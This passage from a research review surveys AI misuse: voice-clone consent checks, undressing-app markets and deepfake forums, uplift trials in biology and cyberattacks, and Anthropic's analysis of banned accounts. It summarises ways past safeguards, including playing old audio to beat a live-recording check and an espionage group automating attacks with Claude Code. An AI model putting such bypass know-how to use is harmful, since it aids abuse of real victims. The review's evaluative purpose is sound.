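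A later case shows that the payment requirement was a small obstacle. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Pindrop, a firm that detects cloned audio, concluded that the recording had probably been made with ElevenLabs' software. The magician who produced it for a political consultant told NBC News that it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1. He came forward himself, so the case provides little evidence about whether payment records would have led investigators to him.

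### Consent checks on voice cloning

A provider can also check that the person whose voice it is cloning has agreed. In the March 2025 study mentioned earlier, Consumer Reports tested how six companies did this by trying to clone a voice from a recording already available online. At ElevenLabs, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, the researchers only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice, and the companies had no technical way to verify this.

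Descript asked the speaker to read out a consent statement and built the clone from that recording. This is a much better check, because a scammer's clip from someone's holiday video wouldn't contain that statement. Resemble AI required a live recording for its basic clone, but the researchers got round this by playing an old recording through a computer's speakers.

In the study, ElevenLabs charged $5 and required only the declaration, while Descript was free and had the strongest consent check of the six. Two years after asking the public about a spoken test, ElevenLabs had kept the paywall and still let people make a quick clone without the test.

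These results are more than a year and a half old, and the companies may have changed their checks. A test like this shows whether a determined person can get past the checks, which takes only one success. Measuring how many people the consent checks turn away would require the companies' records of abandoned attempts, which none of the six has published.

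## Measurements and surveys of undressing apps

Undressing apps require even less proof of consent than most voice-cloning companies. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular undressing websites in July 2024. Only half mentioned that the person in the picture must have agreed, and none checked. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women. The researchers recorded what a customer would see on each site but uploaded no photographs, because they thought it unethical to give such sites pictures of real people. Their findings therefore describe what the sites promise, not how well the tools work.

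### How the apps find and charge customers

Eight of the 20 sites offered a free undressed picture but blurred it or added a large watermark until the user paid, so the free trial was mainly an advertisement. At the cheapest paid level, an image cost 31 cents on average, and prices ranged from 6 cents to $1. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, reports in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that sites in 2026 typically gave one to five free images and then charged 10 to 50 cents each. The institute says competition has driven prices down sharply, but its range is close to the 2024 average of 31 cents.

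Usage limits do little here, because one convincing picture is enough to humiliate a classmate, and it costs less than a bus fare.

Customers also do much of the marketing. Five of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined gave any user two or three free images for each new customer they brought in. Eight sites paid selected promoters a share of the revenue, between 25 and 50 per cent where the site disclosed the rate.

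Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, measured the effect of referral rewards on six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI images. Between June and November 2025, 1,543 users mentioned a commercial undressing app, and two-thirds of them also posted a referral link. Most of this activity came from people who posted only a few times, although some behaved like automated accounts. In October the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could end rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. The drop suggests that rewards drove much of the promotion, although this is one app with no comparison group, and some of its users moved to rivals.

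Paid advertising seems to bring in fewer people than other sources do. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used estimates from SimilarWeb, a web traffic firm, to trace the sources of 161 million visits to the ten busiest undressing sites between December 2025 and February 2026. About 52 per cent were direct, which usually means that someone typed the address or used a bookmark. Search engines supplied 25 per cent, links on other websites 16 per cent, social media 3.6 per cent and display advertisements 2.7 per cent. These are shares of visits, so they understate the role of advertising if people first arrive through an advertisement and then come back on their own.

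The institute found that lists of the best ways to undress someone also included tools with more ordinary descriptions: face-swap tools, photo and video editors, and clothes changers of the kind the fashion trade uses. Some providers had apparently not intended this use but had failed to block it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a test in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face on a nude image, and 70 per cent complied. The other 30 per cent refused, so providers of general tools can block such requests.

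### How many people use them

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites that would turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a sexual image or video. Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest had more than 9 million. Anyone who visited several sites probably counts several times in the total, and some visitors never made a picture. The search left out private groups and anything that ordinary search engines don't show.

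Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, had earlier counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. The audience seems to have grown by two-thirds since then, but the newer list includes more than five times as many providers, so part of the increase may come from a wider search.

Other customers hire a person to do the work. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 offers of sexual AI images on a large freelance marketplace. About three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025, so this part of the trade is new.

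### Which firms could cut the supply

An undressing site depends on many other companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps those connections from more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, news investigations, laws and technical documents. It sorts the technologies by function into 11 kinds in five layers, concentrating on those that several sources documented.

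| Layer | Technologies | Examples of firms that could act |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, AI models, apps and websites | Model developers |
| Distribution | Social networks and sites that publish the images | X |
| Discovery | Forums, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple |
| Infrastructure | Hosts for code and models, cloud services, domain names, sign-in | Amazon, Cloudflare, Google |
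| Payment | Card networks, payment services, cryptocurrency | Visa, Mastercard, PayPal |

Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit of 85 undressing sites, in which Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. In 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue similarly found that Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites it examined and that one domain registrar had registered 65. It found no sign that these suppliers knew what the sites were doing. It also found signs that the same operators ran many of the sites, which would mean there are fewer businesses to pursue than sites.

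The map shows where a firm could step in but not how much abuse that would stop, a question Ding and colleagues leave to future research. Because operators build their sites from standard parts, they can switch suppliers within days, so one company's refusal may achieve little unless others follow.

### The closure of a large site

The best attempt to measure the effect of a service provider refusing to serve a site concerns MrDeepfakes, once the best-known website for sexual fakes of celebrities. It closed in early May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

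Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one shock and looked for its effect on weekly activity at three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the anonymous forum 4chan, and they left the other two unnamed to avoid sending them visitors.

A simple before-and-after count would mislead if all activity on a site was rising anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore built a synthetic control, an artificial comparison made from sections of the same site that carried other kinds of pornography. They gave each of those sections a weight, chosen so that the weighted average tracked the section with fakes as closely as possible before the vote. The estimated effect in week t is the gap that opened afterwards:

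effect(t) = posts in the section with fakes(t) − Σ weight(j) × posts in comparison section j(t)

To judge whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the one affected. They then ranked the sections by how far each departed from its own synthetic control after the vote, relative to before it. The p-value is the rank of the section with fakes divided by the number of sections, so ranking first out of 50 gives a p-value of 0.02.

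| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Site A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |

The 4chan result has the largest gap and the weakest statistical support. The gap is about a third of the roughly 10,000 posts the board received in an average week. Only ten boards were left in the test, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. The board ranked first, but a board picked at random would do so one time in ten.

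The timing is a bigger problem, because an incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April and the House voted three days after it came back. Posting returned to its earlier trend only around 19 May. If people who wanted fakes came back faster than users of other boards, the gap would have opened even without the vote or closure. The count also covers every post on the board, although 86 per cent of 1,000 opening posts checked were requests for sexual fakes.

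The results for the other two sites have lower p-values but other weaknesses. On Site A, the rise began in mid-March, more than a month before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the Act or reacted to a British deadline under the Online Safety Act. A simpler possibility is that AI image tools were improving and attracting users throughout 2025. Ordinary pornography sections would not share that trend, so the synthetic control can't remove it. The same objection applies to Site B's AI-generated section. Site B's "fakes" and "celebrities" sections showed no significant change, and users may have changed how they labelled their posts.

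Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier towards the end, people moving from it could explain only a small part of the growth. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on the site, which ran for about seven years, an average of about 130 posts a week. Site A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week.

The study is fairly good evidence that the closure and the vote didn't cause activity on these three sites to collapse. The trade was resilient in that limited sense, and the 4chan result adds little to the case for this. The evidence that the two events increased activity is weak, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say in places that the Act did. The study also can't show the effects of enforcement, because platforms had no duty to remove images until May 2026.

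### Who makes the images and who asks for them

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from the same 4chan board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. They used automated detectors to pick out 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of them videos.

The people who requested fake images were mostly not the people who made them. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests, typically a photograph of a clothed woman with a description of what the user wanted. Most requesters seem to have lacked the skill to make the picture themselves. The makers mostly used open-weight models on which nobody could enforce safeguards. Only 61 people with usernames posted five or more fakes each, but they posted about a fifth of the total, and one of them posted 780. Some worked for praise and others advertised paid commissions. Several set rules for requests, and some wanted to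 know the woman's name and her relationship to the requester.

Seventeen of the 61 makers also gave technical advice in the threads. On a different 4chan board, Medeiros and colleagues followed 71 named users who began posting fakes after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught others. That doesn't prove that the teaching led them to start, because people who already meant to make fakes would be more likely to ask for help.

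Requesting an image on a message board is less reliable than using a commercial app, which produces one within minutes. Cui and colleagues matched faces within each thread and found an answer to about 23 per cent of requests. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies on the board they studied and found that 0.4 per cent of requests for images got one. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap, but most requests went unanswered by either measure.

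On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, ordinary people appeared in 56 per cent of the fakes and 75 per cent of the requests. The program that separated celebrities from others was 88 per cent accurate on a test of 100 images. It counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on a social network as a celebrity, so a stricter definition would increase ordinary people's share.

Cui and colleagues describe a shift from celebrities to ordinary people, comparing their figure of 56 per cent with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. The comparison is weak because the main site in the earlier research, MrDeepfakes, allowed only celebrities. Results also differ greatly between boards within 4chan. On the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, about 6,100 posts asked for celebrities and only 190 for private individuals, although their text-based method would miss many photos posted without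 explanation.

There is still a good technical reason to expect a shift towards targeting people who aren't famous. Earlier methods needed about 20 clear photographs to fit a model to one person, so celebrities were easier targets. Current tools need only one photograph, and almost everyone has one online.

### Young people

Medeiros and colleagues cite reports since 2023 that pupils at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries used undressing tools on classmates, with at least 600 victims. One North American case involved more than 60 victims. These figures are certainly too low, because they include only incidents that someone discovered, reported and publicised. They also don't measure the share of pupils who have made such images.

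Anonymous surveys can reach pupils whose schools have not caught them, but they depend on people admitting to something shameful and often illegal. Some will deny it and a few will claim it as a joke, which matters a lot when the true share is small. Suppose 2 per cent of 1,000 teenagers say they have made a fake nude. If ten of those 20 are joking, the survey gives double the true figure. A follow-up question about how they found the tool would also rest on those 20 answers. Questions about being a victim miss the many people who never learn that a fake picture of them exists.

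Age checks do little to keep young people off undressing sites. Of the 163 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could open from Britain in April 2026, two verified that users were adults, 61 asked them to click a button saying they were, and 100 did neither.

### App stores, advertisers and payment firms

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, reported 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could show women nude or in minimal clothing. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times and had earned $117 million. Some of them have other uses, so the download count greatly overstates the number of people who undressed someone. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after the report.

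After the removals, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found undressing apps in both stores in March using common search terms, but the same searches found none in June. This is one of the clearer measured effects of any company's action, though it measures only how easily people can find the apps. The searches would miss undressing apps labelled as photo editors, as well as undressing websites.

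Advertising rules have worked less well. Meta bans advertisements for undressing tools, but the institute found that advertisers posted the same advertisement for one tool more than 600 times to British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Meta eventually removed some advertisements for these tools, but others apparently ran for months. Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to such tools on the first page of results, although 47 US state attorneys general had asked the companies in 2025 to block them. Six leading chatbots, including Grok, refused when the institute asked them for a list of these tools.

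The attorneys general also asked card and payment companies to cut off sellers, but many sellers already accepted cryptocurrency. In 2024, 17 of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied accepted it, while eight accepted PayPal and seven took credit cards. Four offered a discount of 10 to 20 per cent for paying in cryptocurrency. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites closely in 2026 and found that some displayed an ordinary card payment page but converted the money to cryptocurrency behind it, which makes it hard for card companies to see what the payment is for. Nobody seems to have measured whether any payment ban reduced the number of images.

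Bans and deletions by companies that host AI models have had mixed effects. One large host banned models of real people in 2025, and Ding and colleagues report that users copied more than 5,000 of them to a rival host. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in requests for and links to such models on 4chan about two months after the ban. Cui and colleagues found an archive that still offered models after their original hosts had deleted them.

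### Laws on fake intimate images

Most laws punish the person who makes or shares the image. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 US states and found that only five explicitly covered technology companies. Tennessee bans tools designed to make such images, so its law could apply to an app before anyone has used it. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue developers whose tools people have used to make such images, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. In May 2026 Minnesota went further and barred anyone who controls a website or app from letting users undress people with it.

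Enforcing a ban like Minnesota's requires a way to decide which tools it covers. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* points out that undressing combines steps that are harmless on their own, such as filling in part of a picture. A store could test each tool with a request, as researchers did with the face-swap services, but it would have to repeat the test whenever an app changed.

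It has been a crime in Britain since February 2026 to create or request such an image of an adult without their consent. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, also criminalises supplying undressing tools. The institute counted the sites open to British users just before that Act, so its count can serve as a baseline but does not measure the Act's effect. The European Union has also moved to ban the tools under its AI Act.

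The US removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, after the three studies that covered 4chan had finished collecting data. Some 4chan users had already adjusted to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Medeiros and colleagues quote one who shared images in encrypted groups, believing the law didn't cover them, and others who dismissed the Act because they had heard of no arrests. Counts of public posts could therefore fall in the next few years simply because users have moved to places where researchers can't count their posts.

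## Controlled trials of what novices can do with AI

Almost anyone who can open an undressing app can cause harm with it. Breaking into a network or making a virus is much harder, and a novice with free access to a chatbot may still fail. Researchers use controlled trials, usually called uplift trials, to test how much AI helps novices with such tasks.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people without training in a field and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups may use ordinary resources such as search engines and videos, and one may also use AI models. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who had the AI. Random assignment should spread clever or determined people evenly between the groups. If the gap in results is too large for chance to explain, the AI probably caused it.

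Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so researchers give them a safe substitute task, such as breaking into a practice computer. The substitute is useful only if success at it predicts success at the dangerous task. Researchers can't check this directly, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking the substitute against other safe tasks. In its example, performance on the substitute should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on the other tasks, which is a low bar because it leaves up to three-quarters unexplained.

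Many uplift trials end in a null result, meaning chance could plausibly have produced the gap between the groups. A null result doesn't show that the AI made no difference, because a small trial can miss a large effect, and a trial whose task is so hard that almost everyone fails will miss nearly any effect. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data, is more informative because its upper end is the largest effect the trial can't rule out. The result still applies only to the people and AI models in the trial.

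### The first tests

OpenAI ran an early test with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They answered questions about creating a biological threat, some using GPT-4 and the internet and others using the internet alone. RAND, a US research institute, asked people to plan a biological attack with or without AI help and had the plans rated for feasibility.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review both tests. GPT-4 improved accuracy mildly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant in either test. These results are now out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and researchers wanted to know whether novices could use that ability.

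### Biology on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. One group could use several AI models together, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the other had only the internet. The AI group beat the internet-only group on seven of the eight tests. Experts had also answered four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

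Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 to 17 per cent, or roughly 3.4 times. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). The effect is large, though the novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

The study has two weaknesses. Six of the eight tests were written or multiple-choice, and the same ten people did all six, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern instead of a random one. The comparison with experts is uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

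On the one test where AI didn't help, the researchers had given everyone the published paper containing the key method. The group without AI scored 58 per cent and the group with it 53 per cent, not a meaningful difference. This suggests that much of the AI's value came from finding the right information.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found a large effect on written work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", which would be right only if hardly anyone in the internet group had succeeded. If 20 per cent of that group had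 succeeded, the odds ratio would imply a success rate of 54 per cent in the AI group, which is 2.7 times as high.

### Biology in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of hands-on work, as opposed to planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five safe laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them any techniques. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual misuse classifiers.

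The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The researchers had assumed a figure when planning the trial, and a separate panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had made predictions.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

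Only nine people finished, five without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were smaller, with ten participants or fewer. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argues that a larger study is more likely to capture the important ways people interact with AI.

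Active Site's trial still rules out very large gains from AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely.

The trial also showed signs of a smaller benefit. About 69 per cent of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

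One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A competing explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chats and laboratory notebooks from the task on which they expected AI to be most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had, in their last attempt, used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 per cent of 56 but 41 per cent of 29.

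The reanalysis suggests that lack of practical skill is a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. It doesn't show how often the internet-only group made the same mistakes, which leaves unclear how much better AI users would have done with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors, and expect that trials with newer models could show more uplift.

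Trials take so long that the models are out of date by the time results appear. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the author thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to repeating it than money. The author proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each new model.

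The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial result and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

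### Computer security

The largest trial in computer security also showed few significant differences between participants with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted three practice attacks, each a chain of steps. Half had AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks.

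On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. It helped novices most with the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. If this holds outside the trial, it matters for free products, because casual users are the most likely to give up at the first obstacle.

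Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals therefore took up time, but the trial doesn't show whether they would deter someone with a criminal motive.

Other evidence suggests that skilled people gain more from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company, in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse. But Hack The Box didn't assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions likewise found that novices succeeded least often.

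RAND's null result soon looked out of date. Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND released *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the trial, people with chatbots had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours to work on them.

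This follow-up had no novices and no control group, and nobody was defending the target systems. It is still strong evidence about ability, because the agent needed very little from its user. The user's skill matters much less when an agent does the work itself than when a chatbot gives advice that the user has to understand and act on.

Sperisen and colleagues say that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out the attacks, and that installation is becoming less of an obstacle as chatbots guide people through it. Bundling, as with Codex in the ChatGPT desktop app, removes much of the remaining difficulty. Nobody tested whether a free Codex user could have solved the same challenges, which would depend partly on OpenAI's safeguards.

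### Chat interfaces for biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that work on proteins or DNA, for example by predicting a protein's shape or proposing a new protein with a given function. They usually need technical inputs, and the user has to choose the settings and judge the output. With a chat interface, the user asks in ordinary language, and a general-purpose model prepares the inputs, runs the tool and explains the output. The design tool stays the same, so this is a form of reframing.

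Many such tools are easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite researchers who counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. The researchers assessed 57 leading tools in detail and found that more than four-fifths had at least one open-source part. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. They found no link between how dangerous a tool was and how hard it was to get, so developers don't seem to be guarding the riskier ones more closely.

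Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that chat interfaces let non-experts use sophisticated tools. They say there is little research on how much more accessible the interfaces make these tools, and that the effect on risk is unclear, particularly for novices compared with experts.

A chat interface could help novices most, since experts can already run the tools. It could also leave novices with designs they can't judge, as happened to people in Active Site's trial who followed wrong advice. Chan and colleagues describe a system called CRISPR-GPT that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments, but those researchers already had access to a laboratory, which someone at home does not. A useful trial would isolate the effect of the chat interface by giving novices the same design tool with and without it.

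### A common measure of harmful uplift

AI companies have promised to watch for this kind of uplift, but they measure it in different ways. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* complains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use different tasks, scoring and reporting, so nobody can compare their results or build on them. It proposes a shared measure, the harmful capability uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

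A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. The proposal also calls for a third test, of the AI working alone, to show whether the person adds anything. That test gives a second ratio:

S = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

On one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, novices scored 41 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without it, while the AI models alone averaged 41 per cent. AI therefore roughly quadrupled the novices' scores (U is about 4), but novices using AI scored about the same as the models alone (S is about 1).

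The proposal treats missing a dangerous effect as worse than raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priorities of a trial. Researchers would decide in advance on the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold effect, and recruit enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If they found no significant difference, they would run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit set beforehand. Active Site's result would probably pass such a test for a fivefold effect, though the researchers had not set that limit in advance.

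The ratio is unstable when few people succeed. If one fewer person in Active Site's internet group had finished, U would have risen from 0.79 to 0.99. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which the proposal treats as a warning that the AI has created a new ability. That warning could be false, because a group of 76 people with no successes is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4 per cent.

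A ratio also doesn't show how many people gain the ability. Suppose that AI raises the success rate on one task from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and on another from 40 to 80 per cent. The ratio is 5 for the first task and 2 for the second, but among 1,000 users, 4 more succeed on the first task and 400 more on the second. When a company is deciding whether to make a tool free, the number of people who gain the ability matters more than the ratio.

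A shared ratio would also tempt readers to compare results that measure different things. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the word *uplift* doesn't specify a study's design or exactly what effect the researchers estimated, which adds to the confusion.

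### What trials leave out about free access

None of these trials varied the price of the AI or how easy it was to obtain. The researchers gave people access and then measured what they could do, so the results don't show who would have sought out the tool because it was free. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists conditions that future trials should vary, including users' familiarity with the model, extra software built around it and the chance to use it repeatedly, but the list does not include price or ease of signing up.

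The trials also removed many of the differences between a keen user and a casual one. Active Site supplied the devices, gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before splitting them into groups, and paid them by the hour with a bonus for completing the study. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Someone who finds a free agent in a menu has no such reason to persist. Even with this support, some people in the AI group hardly used the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image to them.

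The comparison group is also becoming less realistic. To keep AI away from the internet-only group, Active Site had to block chatbots and the AI answers in search results. Outside a trial, a person who can't access one company's free agent can often use another company's free chatbot. The trials compare AI with no AI, so they probably overstate how much one more free product adds when free alternatives exist. They could understate it if the new product is an agent and the alternatives only give advice.

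Researchers could measure the effect of price directly by offering a large group of ordinary people the same coding agent, randomly assigning each person a free version, a $20-a-month version or one that is already installed. They would record who used it and then test the users on a safe task. The chocolate experiments on zero prices had a similar design, but they measured only what people chose. This trial would show whether people attracted by a free offer are more or less capable than those who pay, but it couldn't measure their intent.

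In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomised trial with 573 consultants, some of whom used ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on three tasks, but the researchers found no evidence that they were better at technical questions afterwards without it. If the same is true of harmful tasks, a provider that ends a free trial or closes an account also takes away most of the ability the user gained from the tool.

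## Reports on banned accounts and criminal markets

Controlled trials can't measure intent, but reports on banned accounts provide some evidence of it, because most people AI companies ban for hacking were trying to hack real targets.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques.

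They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clearly the user meant harm, their technical skill, signs of known attackers and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and how much the product could automate |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences |

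Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and no other technique predicted a high score as well.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half-year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work more easily, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

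The scoring method may explain another part. Up to 35 of the 100 points depend on the model and the product, so the same person making the same request would probably score higher after Anthropic released a better model. The most common techniques hardly changed between the two periods, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both. Activity shifted modestly towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered. Searches for user accounts there rose by 8.9 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

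### Whether skill or access mattered

About 80 per cent of the banned users had misused Claude Code. Anthropic did not give the share of all customers who use Claude Code, so it is unclear whether the coding agent attracts offenders. The figure may also be inflated because the study covered only accounts with detailed records, and an agent that runs commands probably leaves a fuller record than a chat does. People who used only the chat product had about the same risk scores as those who used Claude Code, even though the scoring formula gives extra points for agents.

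Claude rated each user's technical skill from their prompts and tool use. This rating had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so rated skill accounts for about 8 per cent of its variation (0.28 squared). Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled.

That may be true, but the way accounts are selected could by itself produce a weak correlation. Suppose Anthropic notices an account only if its user seems expert or is doing obvious damage. Nearly all the unskilled users it notices will be doing damage, while some of the skilled ones will have done little. Skill would then look unimportant among banned users even if it mattered a lot among users as a whole. Some individual ratings could also be wrong, since an expert who gives an agent a short instruction can look like a beginner.

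The analysis can't show that low skill or free access brought these people in, because it doesn't report how many were beginners, whether they were on free or paid plans, or whether they had attacked anyone before using Claude. Anthropic released Cowork, its agent for office workers, only in January 2026, so the analysis also covers little of the period after its release. Anthropic could learn more by comparing bans per 1,000 users on each plan before and after a price change, although differences in how closely it monitored each plan would still distort the result.

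### Skilled attackers benefit too

The highest-scoring attacker in the analysis was a skilled group whose espionage campaign, reported in November 2025, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. It stood out because its operators had built software around Claude Code that let the agent carry out long stretches of an attack, while people set the overall direction and kept control of the final theft of data.

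Free offers can also help people like this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers exploit free trials and throwaway accounts to get premium models cheaply.

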